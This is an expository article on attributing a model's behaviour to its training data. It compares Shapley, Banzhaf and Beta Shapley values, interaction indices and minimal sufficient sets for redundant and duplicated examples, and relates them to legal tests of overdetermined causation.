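The proof shows that a redundant player can have a positive Shapley value. A game with no redundancy can have the same values. When both players are necessary, each gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½, just as in the redundant game. Shapley values alone therefore can't distinguish the two games.

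### What two more measurements can show

If an example's effect alone is 1, it was enough by itself to teach the model the claim. If its leave-one-out effect is 1, the model couldn't have learned the claim without it. Measuring both effects for all n examples takes at most 2n + 2 training runs: one on each example alone, one with each example left out, one on no data and one on all the data.

The Shapley value includes both measurements, but each has a weight of only 1/n, and neither can be recovered from the average. The two measurements also don't distinguish between the intermediate cases. In the table, both are zero whether the model needs any two of the ten examples or any nine, and both would also be zero for an irrelevant document.

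*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem with leave-one-out in teams of language models where every model has an identical clone. The paper leaves redundant teams out of its standard test for this reason, so its main results don't show how well its method handles redundancy.

For language models, the effect of training on one example alone also depends on the starting point. A model trained from scratch on one web page can't answer questions about cheese, even if that page would have been enough for a model that already knew English. Both measurements would then be zero for each of the ten pages that make the false claim.

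Suppose a large body of general text is one player, and the model makes the claim if it has trained on this text and on at least one of m pages. A page gets credit only if the general text comes first and that page comes second among these m + 1 players. The general text gets credit whenever at least one page comes before it. The Shapley values are therefore

each page: 1 / [m(m + 1)]

general text: m / (m + 1)

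With one page, the page and the general text each get 1/2. With ten pages, each page gets about 0.009 and the general text gets 0.91. Together the ten pages get only 0.09, although removing all of them would still remove the claim. So the shares of a group of copies don't always add up to the effect of removing the whole group.

If the general text is instead part of the baseline, as in Wang and colleagues' language experiment, each page on its own has an effect of 1, and each of ten pages again gets a share of 0.1.

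### Redundancy depends on the scale of the utility

So far, one copy has been as good as many. Suppose instead that each additional copy halves the probability that the model fails to make the claim, so that k copies produce the claim with probability

1 − (1/2)ᵏ

The model produces the claim with a probability of 0.5 after training on one copy, 0.75 after two, and about 0.999 after ten. If the utility is this probability, each of the ten copies gets a Shapley value of about 0.1. The leave-one-out effect of each copy is only about 0.001, because the probability is already 0.998 with nine copies.

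We could also measure utility as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability of failure. With k copies this equals k, so each copy adds 1 to the utility of any coalition it joins.

| Utility | Shapley value of each of ten copies | Leave-one-out effect | Effect alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the claim | 0.0999 | 0.00098 | 0.5 |
| −log₂ of the probability of failure | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The copies look almost completely redundant on one scale and completely independent on the other, even though both scales describe the same models and rank every coalition in the same order. Redundancy in this sense depends on the utility as well as the data.

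The right scale depends on the question. Deleting one copy does almost nothing to stop the model from making the false claim, since the probability only falls from 0.9990 to 0.9980. But if a million people ask the model, the same deletion roughly doubles the number who don't get the claim, from about 980 to about 1,950. Changes in the logarithm of the probability that the model doesn't make the claim measure this ratio.

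The more common measure, the log-probability of the answer, is instead almost flat near certainty, like the probability itself. The tenth copy raises the base-2 log-probability by only 0.0014. Using a logarithm therefore removes redundancy only if it is the logarithm of the failure probability.

*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) uses a utility between these extremes. The players are a language model's attempts at a problem, and the method rewards attempts that add to the variety of a group. For s identical attempts, the utility is log(1 + cs), where c is a positive constant and log is the natural logarithm. More copies always increase it, but by less each time. Symmetry and efficiency give each of m copies

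log(1 + cm) / m

With c = 1 and m = 10, each attempt has a Shapley value of 0.24, a leave-one-out effect of 0.095 and an effect of 0.69 on its own. Leave-one-out still gives less credit than the Shapley value, but the difference is much smaller than when one copy is as good as ten.

Copies can also make each other more effective. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) cites a 2022 finding that language models generate a passage about 1,000 times more often, on average, if it appears ten times in the training data than if it appears once. This finding would fit a rate that grows with the cube of the number of copies. At that rate, if a model trained on one copy generated the passage once in some large number of outputs, it would generate the passage 729 times in the same number of outputs if trained on nine copies, and 1,000 times if trained on ten.

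With this rate as the utility, each of the ten copies gets a Shapley value of 100. One copy alone raises the rate by 1, while removing one of the ten lowers it by 271. This is closer to the case in which every copy is necessary, even though the copies are identical. The rate can't keep growing this way once the model produces the passage nearly every time, so copies may reinforce each other when the behaviour is rare and become redundant when it is common.

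### Why small shares are hard to estimate

Permutation sampling has difficulty with redundant examples even when every training run gives an exact result. Return to the case in which any one of m examples is enough. In each random order, one of them gets a credit of 1 and the others get 0. After T orders, the standard error of an example's estimated share, relative to its true share of 1/m, is

√[(m − 1) / T]

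Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about 100 × (m − 1) orders, which is 900 for ten copies and 99,900 for 1,000 copies.

Stopping after too few orders gives misleading results. After 100 orders with 1,000 copies, about 905 copies would have an estimated share of zero, and the other 95 or so would each have at least 0.01, ten times the true value. The scores would make a few documents look responsible and most look irrelevant, even though all of them are identical.

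Truncation offsets most of the extra computation, because it can stop training in each order at the first copy. If m copies are scattered at random among n examples, the first is at position (n + 1)/(m + 1) on average, so each order needs fewer training runs as m grows.

| Copies (m) | Orders for a 10% error | Trainings per order | Total trainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | about n/3 | about 33n |
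| 10 | 900 | about n/11 | about 82n |
| 1,000 | 99,900 | about n/1,001 | about 100n |

The total number of training runs therefore levels off at about 100n, which is still ten million for a dataset of 100,000 examples. It would be higher in practice, because random differences between runs can make the method stop too early or too late.

Truncation saves very little when the model needs all m examples, because the utility doesn't change until the last one is added. With 1,000 necessary examples, estimating a share with 10% error would take nearly 100,000n training runs. That is about 1,000 times as many as for 1,000 redundant examples, although the shares are the same in both cases.

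Averaging over the sampled orders discards information about when the utility changed in each one. With ten relevant examples in a dataset of 1,000, the claim first appears after an average of 91 examples if any one of the ten is enough, and after 910 if the model needs them all. Someone who recorded when the change occurred could tell these cases apart without any further training.

Finding the copies in advance would save even more computation. The m copies together receive a credit of 1 in every order, so dividing that credit equally among them gives their exact shares after a single order. Interchangeable examples are easy to find when they are exact copies, but much harder when they are paraphrases.

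### How common are duplicates and paraphrases?

Developers usually remove many duplicates before training, but the number they find varies greatly between collections. *K2-V2* (2025) describes TxT360, a text collection that includes 99 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl. Its creators removed about 17% of the documents as exact duplicates, then searched the remaining 40.21 billion for near-duplicates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, reports removing only 418 of 298,102 documents (0.225% of the data).

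Partial overlap was much more common in the Polish collection. After removing the duplicates, the researchers sampled 2,944 documents and found that for 180 of them, about 6%, the rest of the collection contained at least half of the document's text. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists page templates, quotations and copied code among the typical causes of such overlap in web data. Removing whole documents doesn't address it, because the rest of each document may be unique.

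Some passages appear many times in training data even after deduplication. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) studied SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its creators had already removed near-identical documents, which made up almost half of the original data, but over 700,000 sequences still appeared at least 1,000 times each.

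Shilov and colleagues chose 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each and searched 5% of the collection for similar ones. Extrapolating to the whole collection, they estimated that each sequence had about 4,000 further close variants and more than 20,000 looser ones. If any one of the exact copies or close variants were enough to produce some behaviour, each would get about 1/5,000 of the credit, instead of the 1/1,000 it would get if only exact copies counted. These sequences were chosen because they were heavily repeated, and most text has far fewer copies. According to the 2023 survey, duplication follows a power law, with a small proportion of the data repeated very many times.

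A similar passage is sometimes only a partial substitute. Shilov and colleagues planted artificial passages and altered versions of them in the training data of four small language models. They measured memorisation by how easily someone could tell from a model's predictions that it had seen the original passage. A version with 10% of its tokens replaced counted for roughly 0.6 of an exact copy, and one with half replaced counted for 0.13 to 0.19. For one of the models, they also tested paraphrases written by other language models, which counted for 0.13 to 0.34.

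These numbers apply to memorising particular wording. The near-duplicates in SlimPajama included Wikipedia articles about French communes that followed almost the same template. Such articles are interchangeable for teaching a model the template, but not for teaching it facts about a particular commune. The number of redundant examples therefore depends on the behaviour being explained.

Paraphrases can be much closer substitutes when the behaviour is solving a problem. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for training examples that would teach a model to solve particular test problems despite different wording. They searched all the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, a language model with public training data. They used another language model to check whether the closest matches were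 true equivalents.

A search of the training data found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. More equivalents probably exist, since the search covered only the closest matches and the judge missed some of them. The usual methods for removing test problems from training data caught few of these examples. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces equivalents, and all the methods together removed 10.9% of them. For MBPP, the combined methods removed only 0.6%.

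Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Exact copies and reworded equivalents each raised its accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Similar texts that weren't equivalent hardly changed it. Counting copies by searching for matching wording would therefore miss many examples that could have taught the model the same thing, and so underestimate m.

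More examples may also be redundant for larger models. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) report in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act more like exact duplicates as models become more capable. Suppose a small model can learn a claim about cheese only from an English page, while a large model can learn it equally well from the page's French translation. When someone asks about the claim in English, the English page gets all the credit in the small model and half of it in the large one. Using a small model as a proxy to save compute could therefore produce the wrong shares of credit, even if both models give the same answer.

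## Do other weightings, or sets of examples, give a clearer answer?

The Shapley value gives each of m redundant copies of an example 1/m of the credit because it weights every coalition size equally. Other semivalues weight the sizes differently, and some give each copy far more or far less credit.

Every semivalue in common use can be described as an average of how much an example adds to random coalitions of the other examples. Each of the others is included with probability t, and the example's average contribution is then averaged over different values of t. The semivalues differ only in how much weight they give each value of t.

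Suppose again that any one of m examples is enough to produce a behaviour. An example adds 1 to a coalition that contains none of the other m − 1, and 0 to any other coalition. Each of the others is absent with probability 1 − t, so the average contribution is

(1 − t)ᵐ⁻¹

At t = 0 the coalition is empty, so the credit is the example's effect alone, which is 1. This tests whether the example is sufficient. At t = 1 the coalition contains all the other examples, so the credit is the leave-one-out effect, which is 0 if m is at least 2. At t = 1/2 every coalition is equally likely, so the credit is the Banzhaf value, which is 1/2ᵐ⁻¹ here. The Shapley value is the uniform average of (1 − t)ᵐ⁻¹ over t from 0 to 1, which is 1/m.

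*Beta Shapley* keeps the average over t but lets the weight vary. Its Beta(α, β) version weights t in proportion to (1 − t)^(α−1) × t^(β−1), so Beta(1, 1) is the Shapley value. Beta(16, 1), which did best in most of the paper's tests, has the weight 16(1 − t)¹⁵ and favours small coalitions. Multiplying this by (1 − t)ᵐ⁻¹ and averaging gives each of m sufficient examples a credit of

16 / (m + 15)

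The order of the two numbers is easy to get wrong, because in standard notation this distribution of t would be Beta(1, 16). Lin and colleagues describe Beta Shapley as drawing t from the ordinary Beta(α, β) distribution, which would make Beta(16, 1) favour large coalitions instead of small ones.

If the model needs all m examples, an example contributes only when the other m − 1 are present, so its average contribution is tᵐ⁻¹. With ten examples, the credits are as follows.

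| Weighting | Each example, if any 1 of 10 is enough | Sum of those ten credits | Each example, if all 10 are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 (effect alone) | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Beta(16, 1) | 0.64 | 6.4 | 0.0000005 |
| Shapley | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Banzhaf (t = 1/2) | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| t = 1 (leave-one-out) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Beta(16, 1) separates the two cases that the Shapley value does not. The Banzhaf value doesn't separate them either, because at t = 1/2 the other examples are as likely to be all present as all absent. The Banzhaf value also gives redundant examples almost no credit. In the earlier comparison, 1,000 pages teach the same false claim (worth 0.8), and one unrelated page is about dairy farms (worth 0.01). The Banzhaf value gives each of the 1,000 pages a credit with about 300 zeros after the decimal point. Beta(16, 1) gives each of them 0.0126, which ranks them above the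 dairy page, but they would rank below it if there were more than 1,265 of them.

### Looking at every value of t

The curve of an example's expected contribution against t is more useful than any average over t, which loses information about where the example contributed. If any k of m examples are enough, an example contributes when exactly k − 1 of the others are present, and its expected contribution is largest at t = (k − 1)/(m − 1). The curve peaks at t = 0 if one example is enough, at t = 1 if all are needed, and somewhere between otherwise. The Shapley value is the area under the curve, which is always 1/m, so it doesn't distinguish these cases.

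Lin and colleagues plotted something close to this for one of their altered image collections, in which 50 of the 50,000 training images carried a mark that caused mistakes. They trained models on random subsets of many sizes and scored how strongly each model gave the wrong answer to a marked test image. The score rose from about zero to about one as the subsets grew from 10% to 50% of the data, then stayed flat. Subsets in that range contain 5 to 25 marked images on average.

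Neither simple test would have worked here, because a single marked image was not enough to cause the mistake and removing one from the full data made no difference. Since nobody knows beforehand where the rise will be, Lin and colleagues recommend sampling several values of t. The models they train for this could also be used to estimate the curve.

### The arguments for Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf

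*Beta Shapley*, first released in 2021, gives a statistical reason for favouring small coalitions. An example usually changes a model less as the training set grows, so in large coalitions its contribution is small compared with the random variation between coalitions. The researchers mislabelled a tenth of 200 training examples and compared their contributions with those of the correctly labelled ones. The mislabelled examples stood out in small coalitions, but the two groups were hard to distinguish in coalitions of more than about 150 examples.

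In the main experiment, the researchers flipped 10% of the labels in 15 datasets, trained logistic regressions, and used each semivalue to find the wrong labels. They scored the results by F1, which reaches 1 only if a method flags every mislabelled example and nothing else. Beta(16, 1) averaged 0.458, Data Shapley 0.411 and leave-one-out 0.178. Measuring only the effect of adding each example to one other example scored 0.442, so a method can weight small coalitions too heavily. Data Shapley did slightly better than the others at choosing examples to remove from the full dataset. The researchers attribute this to the task depending partly on contributions to large coalitions.

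Changing the weights can reverse the ranking, as it does with the dairy page. *Beta Shapley* defends giving up efficiency by pointing out that multiplying every score by a constant doesn't change the ranking, but changing the weights does more than rescale the scores.

*Data Banzhaf* (2022) addresses the problem of seed noise. It calculates how much the utilities would have to change to reverse the order of two examples, when one is better by at least τ on average at every coalition size. The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all coalitions. With ten training examples, the order is safe up to a change of τ for leave-one-out, 5.8τ for the Shapley value and 16τ for the Banzhaf value. No other semivalue has a higher limit than Banzhaf, because the most damaging changes are to the coalitions with the most weight, and the Banzhaf value weights all coalitions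 equally.

This is a worst-case result. For noise that isn't adversarial, another fixed value of t can give more stable rankings on some datasets. The condition about every coalition size also excludes the redundant examples that matter here. When all the other data are present, a second copy of a claim adds no more than an irrelevant document does, so τ is zero for that pair and the theorem gives no guarantee.

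The Banzhaf value has a computational advantage. At t = 1/2, an example's value is the average utility of coalitions that contain it minus the average utility of those that don't, so every trained model can be used to estimate every example's value. For a fixed overall error, the number of trainings grows as n log n, compared with n² log n for permutation sampling of Shapley values. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) applies the Banzhaf value to nearest-neighbour classifiers, for which Jia and colleagues had found a fast Shapley formula.

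Redundancy removes much of this advantage. If the data contains ten copies of a claim, only one in 1,024 random halves of the data contains none of them, so a thousand training runs might produce a single model that doesn't reproduce the claim.

### What later comparisons found

*Data Banzhaf* tested seven semivalues with neural networks on 13 datasets. When the researchers used the values to decide how often to train on each example, the Banzhaf value gave the best accuracy on 11 datasets, counting one tie. It was best at finding wrong labels on only six datasets, while Data Shapley and Beta(4, 1) were each best on three and leave-one-out on one.

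Semmler and de Benito Delgado (2024), in *[Re] Classwise-Shapley values for data valuation*, independently repeated this kind of comparison on nine datasets. They removed the highest-valued examples and measured how fast accuracy fell. The Banzhaf value was best at this, except on data with many classes of very unequal size. It did not outperform the other methods at finding wrong labels, where a version of the Shapley value that treats each class separately did best. The Banzhaf estimates used 5,000 trained models, whereas the Shapley and Beta Shapley estimates needed roughly 125,000 for a training set of 500. These results are good evidence that the Banzhaf value needs little computation for how well it performs. They are weak evidence about overdetermination, because no test included a planted behaviour that several examples could each produce.

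Another problem with small coalitions is that a learning algorithm designed for a full dataset may not behave sensibly on a tiny one, as Diehl and Wilson (2025) point out in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*. For example, a standard linear regression with 100 input variables has no unique solution for 80 records, so someone has to decide what utility to assign them. One popular software package ignores coalitions of fewer than five examples by default.

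Diehl and Wilson tried treating small coalitions as if they contained no data, with cut-offs of up to 10% of the dataset. In a credit dataset, the choice of cut-off could change a typical example's Shapley value by about five times the average value. It also changed Shapley rankings a lot but hardly affected Banzhaf rankings. Beta(16, 1) should be even more sensitive than the Shapley value, because in a large dataset it puts about 81% of its weight on coalitions smaller than a tenth of the data, compared with 10% for Shapley and almost none for Banzhaf.

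The Banzhaf value was no more stable than the Shapley value when Diehl and Wilson changed the performance score instead, for instance by taking the square root of a regression's error. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and Heymann (2025) propose a way to measure how much a ranking would shift under other performance scores. They also find that the choice of semivalue can increase or reduce the shift.

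### The price of dropping efficiency

Credits under these other rules don't generally add up to the total. In the three-document game, A names Canada outright, while B and C imply it together. At a given t, A adds 1 unless B and C are both present, so its average contribution is 1 − t². B adds 1 only if C is present and A is absent, so its average contribution is t(1 − t), as is C's.

| Weighting | A | B | C | Sum |
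|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 (effect alone) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Beta(16, 1) | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.10 |
| Shapley | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf (t = 1/2) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| t = 1 (leave-one-out) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Banzhaf values are easy to interpret. A's is 3/4 because adding A changes the answer in three of the four coalitions that B and C can form, counting the empty one. But the credits sum to 5/4 for a behaviour worth 1, and with ten redundant copies they sum to only 0.02. Every semivalue other than the Shapley value gives credits with the wrong sum in some games, because only the Shapley value meets all four requirements.

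Rescaling the Banzhaf values afterwards gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, but sacrifices additivity. Suppose a second question gets the right answer only if A is in the training data. Rescaling the credits for each question separately gives B a total of 0.200, but rescaling them for both questions together gives it 0.222, even though B has no effect on the second question.

### Interactions between pairs

None of these rules says how examples work together, because each produces one number per example. An interaction index gives a number to a pair. For examples i and j and a coalition S that contains neither, it starts from

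v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The interaction between two training examples is the effect of adding both to a coalition minus the sum of the effects of adding each alone. It is negative if one example makes the other less useful and positive if it makes the other more useful. The Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over coalitions of the remaining examples, where each example is included independently with probability t, and t is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

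If any one of m examples is enough, the expression is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when none of the other m − 2 is present, and 0 otherwise. The average of −(1 − t)ᵐ⁻² is −1/(m − 1). If all m are needed, the expression is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when the other m − 2 are all present, and 0 otherwise. The average of tᵐ⁻² is 1/(m − 1). The sign of the average therefore distinguishes the two cases, even though their Shapley shares are identical.

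In the three-document game, the index is −1/2 for A and B, −1/2 for A and C, and +1/2 for B and C. These values fit the game well, since A can replace either B or C, while B and C work only together.

The sign of the interaction is less helpful when the model needs some of the examples but not all. A pair then has a positive interaction in coalitions two examples short of the number needed and a negative one in coalitions one short. These cancel exactly in the Shapley index, but not with the Banzhaf weighting, t = 1/2.

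| What the model needs | Shapley value of each | Shapley interaction of each pair | Banzhaf interaction of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of the 10 | 0.1 | −0.111 | −0.004 |
| Any 2 of the 10 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.027 |
| Any 9 of the 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.027 |
| All 10 | 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.004 |

The Banzhaf interaction is negative if five or fewer of the ten documents are enough and positive if the model needs six or more. But it is small in every row of the table, and noise could easily change its sign. A Shapley interaction of zero is no evidence that two documents are unrelated, because any two of ten interchangeable documents can have an interaction of zero.

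Interactions also depend on the scale used to measure utility. If each copy halves the probability that the model fails to make a claim, the interaction between copies is negative when the utility is the probability of the claim, but zero when it is minus the logarithm of the failure probability.

The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 499,500 for 1,000 examples to about 1.25 billion for 50,000. The index for each pair gets closer to zero as the number of copies grows. With 1,000 sufficient copies it is about −0.001, which is as hard to detect as the Shapley value.

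### Sets that are enough, and sets whose removal is enough

Listing sets of examples gives a more direct answer. A minimal sufficient set produces the behaviour when the model trains on it alone, but not if any member is missing. In the three-document game, the minimal sufficient sets are {A} and {B, C}. Deleting a minimal removal set from the full data ends the behaviour, but deleting only part of it doesn't. In the same game, the minimal removal sets are {A, B} and {A, C}.

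If adding data never removes the behaviour, the list of sufficient sets determines the list of removal sets, and vice versa. A removal set must contain at least one example from every sufficient set, because otherwise a whole sufficient set would remain after the deletion. Ten interchangeable examples each have a Shapley value of 0.1 whether the behaviour requires one of them, all ten or any number in between, but the sets distinguish these cases.

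| What the model needs | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal removal sets |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of the 10 | 10 sets of 1 | 1 set of 10 |
| Any 2 of the 10 | 45 sets of 2 | 10 sets of 9 |
| Any 9 of the 10 | 10 sets of 9 | 45 sets of 2 |
| All 10 | 1 set of 10 | 10 sets of 1 |

Someone explaining a false claim can use the middle column, and someone who wants to delete it can use the last.

Repeated binary search can find one minimal sufficient set with few trainings. The method puts the examples in any order and searches for the shortest opening stretch that produces the behaviour. The last example in that stretch must belong to the set, so the method moves it to the front, discards everything after the stretch, and searches again. It stops when the examples moved to the front are enough by themselves. Finding each member of the set takes about log₂ n trainings. In a dataset of 100,000 examples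 where one page is enough, the search takes about 17 trainings, plus one to check the page alone. Estimating the Shapley values of redundant copies to within 10% would take about ten million trainings.

The same search can find removal sets by removing examples instead of adding them, but removal sets can be much larger. If 1,000 pages each teach the claim, the search has to identify all of them, which takes about 17,000 trainings. Explaining the behaviour therefore takes far fewer trainings than finding out how to delete it.

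Each search finds only one sufficient set, and which one depends on the order in which it tries the examples. Starting with A finds {A} and doesn't show that B and C would also have been enough. Listing every set can be impractical, since there are about 10²⁹ minimal sufficient sets when any 50 of 100 examples are enough. Even with a full list, finding the smallest removal set is the hitting set problem, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in general.

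Real training data also break the search's assumption that a sufficient set stays sufficient when examples are added. In the cheese table, training on A alone gives "Canada" a probability of 0.90, and adding a page that names Italy lowers it to 0.50. If the behaviour is defined as a probability of at least 0.8, {A} is sufficient but the larger set isn't. Someone has to choose that threshold, and a result near it could change with the random seed. For a language model, the search also has to keep general text in the baseline.

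### Interactions in a real training set

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) looked for interactions among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Their method needs less computation than its predecessor, *SPEX* (2025), which finds interactions among the parts of a prompt. They relied entirely on results from 300,000 models that other researchers had already trained, each on a random half of the images.

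For each of 60 test images, they scored every model by how strongly it preferred the correct class to the most likely wrong one, then fitted a set of decision trees to predict this score from the list of training images the model had seen. The trees can be rewritten as a sum of the building blocks from the proof of the Shapley theorem, with a multiplier for each group of training images. When two training images share the test image's label, a negative multiplier for the pair suggests that they are redundant, and a positive one suggests that they help more together than separately.

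The redundant pairs that Butler and colleagues show are mostly pictures that look very similar. The reinforcing groups include images from different classes, which may help the model learn the boundary between them. These results are plausible, but the evidence is a set of examples. Nobody retrained the model without the pairs to check the predicted effects, and the researchers note that one supposedly reinforcing group for a picture of a frog contained redundant birds.

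The data also limit what the trees could learn. The sample of 300,000 models is less than a fifth as large, per player, as the smallest sample in the paper's tests on prompts. A pair's multiplier describes what would happen after training on those two images alone, but every real model trained on about 25,000, so the estimate depends on how the trees extrapolate. If 20 images could each produce some behaviour, only about one in a million random halves of the training set would lack all of them, so probably every one of the 300,000 models trained on at least one.

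Butler and colleagues also show how to use interactions to choose a set to remove. Once the trees are a sum of building blocks, finding the r players whose removal changes the prediction most is an integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which each player is either kept or removed. Standard software can solve it when there are few blocks. On prompts, removing the sets chosen this way changed the model's output over 20% more than removing sets chosen by scoring each part separately. They didn't apply this step to training images. Proposing a set of images this way would require no further training, and retraining once without that set would be a first test of whether the behaviour disappears.

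## Does a fractional share say what caused the behaviour?

Suppose 1,000 web pages in a training set contain the claim that caciocavallo comes from Canada, and any one of them would have been enough for a model already trained on English to learn it. Each page then has a Shapley value of 0.001.

One objection is that 0.001 misdescribes the page, which would have produced the false answer alone. Its value would have been 1 if nobody had written the others, and would fall to 0.0005 if somebody posted another thousand, so the number depends mostly on what other people wrote. The page would also have got 0.001 if it had supplied one of 1,000 facts that the model had to combine, even though it would then have had no effect alone. Anyone who reads the fraction as a measure of what caused the answer will conclude that neither this page nor any of the other 999 mattered much, and so that the answer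 had no important cause.

### Two fires

Lawyers have discussed this problem since at least the 1930s. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) uses an example from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. Rosaria and Vincenzo are camping separately in a dry forest, and each neglects to put out a campfire. The fires spread, merge and destroy a hunting lodge. Either fire alone would have destroyed the lodge.

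The usual legal test of causation is the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. Either Rosaria's fire or Vincenzo's would have burned down the lodge without the other, so by this test neither fire caused the loss. When the utility is either 0 or 1, an example passes the but-for test exactly when its leave-one-out effect is 1.

Courts have generally held both people liable when their negligently started fires merge, but Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, found that courts were less consistent in similar cases. In one, a man died of two bullet wounds, either of which would have killed him. His family won on appeal against the maker of a defective bulletproof vest, although the vest could have stopped only one of the bullets. In another, a company leased out a car with defective brakes,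 and the driver hit a pedestrian without trying to brake. The court did not treat the company as a cause of the injury.

### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Many legal scholars prefer the NESS test, which Richard Wright developed from earlier work by Hart, Honoré and Mackie. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". As Braham and van Hees (2009) define it in *Degrees of Causation*, an event is a cause of an outcome if some set of events meets three conditions:

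1. The set includes the event and is sufficient for the outcome.
2. Everything in the set actually happened.
3. Without the event, the rest of the set would not be sufficient.

Rosaria's fire passes because it is a sufficient set by itself. The test also covers causes that are not sufficient alone. In another example from the Restatement, three people lean on a parked car, and the force of any two is enough to send it down a mountain. No single push is necessary or sufficient, but each is a necessary element of a sufficient pair. In the three-document game, A passes by itself and B and C pass as a pair, and all 1,000 web pages also pass.

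Braham and van Hees call this the weak NESS test. The strong test also requires every other member of the set to be necessary, so the set must be minimally sufficient. If adding events never prevents the outcome, both tests identify the same causes. Removing unnecessary events one at a time from a sufficient set eventually leaves only necessary ones, and any event that was necessary at the start will be among them.

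Under the same condition, and with a utility of 0 or 1, an example is a NESS cause exactly when its Shapley value is above zero. A positive value means that adding the example raises the utility of at least one coalition from 0 to 1. That coalition and the example together form a sufficient set in which the example is necessary. An exact value of 0.001 therefore shows that the page was a cause just as conclusively as a value of 0.5 would.

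Estimated values are less reliable, because sampling too few random orders would leave most of the 1,000 pages with a value of zero. And if the utility is a probability, almost every document changes it a little, so someone has to choose the probability at which the model counts as having learned the claim.

*Structural* theories of causation give the same answer about redundant causes, but with a different test. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* describes three marksmen who shoot a barrister at the same time, each with a fatal shot. To test whether one shot is a cause, we suppose that the other two marksmen hadn't fired. The death then depends on the remaining shot, so that shot is a cause. The equivalent test for a web page is to remove the other 999 and see whether the last one makes a difference.

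Neither test narrows the list of causes much. If a model can't answer questions about cheese without the general text it learned English from, that text is a necessary element of every sufficient set for every answer it gives. Ferey and Dehez avoid the problem by including only wrongdoers as players. Someone studying a training set has no similar list of suspects to start from, which is one reason to measure how much each cause contributed.

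### Counting the sets

Braham and van Hees build such a measure from the weak NESS test. They accept that an action either is or isn't necessary to a particular sufficient set, but one action can be necessary to more sets than another. They therefore count the sets each action is necessary to and divide by the total for all actions, so the shares add up to 1.

One of their examples has the same structure as the three-document game. Three toxins enter a river. The first kills the fish by itself, while the second and third kill them only together. The first is necessary in three of the sets sufficient to kill the fish: the first alone, the first with the second, and the first with the third. The second and third are each necessary in one, the set containing just those two. The shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, which are the rescaled Banzhaf values from the previous section.

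Counting only minimal sufficient sets would give each toxin 1/3. Braham and van Hees reject that method because it does not distinguish an action that is enough alone from one that needs help. Their example is a committee that passes a proposal if the first member supports it or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote in favour. Counting minimal sets gives the first member 1/13 and each of the others 3/13, although the first member alone can pass any proposal that the other four can pass together.

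Ferey and Dehez also use degrees of causation, but measure them with the Shapley value. The players are the wrongdoers, and a coalition's utility is the damage its members would have done if everyone else had behaved properly. They call a causation game overdetermined if at least one player adds nothing to the damage done by all the others but adds something to the damage done by a smaller group. Each wrongdoer then pays damages equal to their Shapley value.

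In one of their cases, three firms pour chemicals into a salmon pond, where anything above 75 units is lethal. Firm 1 pours in 50 units and the other two pour in 30 each, so the fish die only if firm 1 and at least one other firm pollute. The firms' Shapley shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

| What produces the outcome | Shapley value | Measure preferred by Braham and van Hees | Minimal sets only |
|---|---|---|---|
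| Either of two (the fires) | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Any two of three (the car) | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| The first, or the other two together (the documents) | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 1/3 each |
| The first with at least one other (the pond) | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| The first, or any three of four others (the committee) | 3/5, and 1/10 each | 11/23, and 3/23 each | 1/13, and 3/13 each |

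The measures agree in the first two rows because the players are interchangeable. For the same reason, each of the 1,000 web pages gets 0.001 under all three. Replacing the Shapley value with another way of dividing the same total doesn't resolve the objection.

In the three-document game, the difference between 2/3 and 3/5 comes from the weights on the coalitions. Braham and van Hees count A's three contributions equally. The Shapley value gives twice as much weight to A's contribution to the empty coalition as to each of its contributions to B alone and C alone.

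The rows for the documents and the pond have identical Shapley values, although document A was sufficient but not necessary and firm 1 was necessary but not sufficient. The preferred measure doesn't distinguish the two cases either. A share of 2/3 therefore doesn't show whether a document or firm could have produced the outcome alone.

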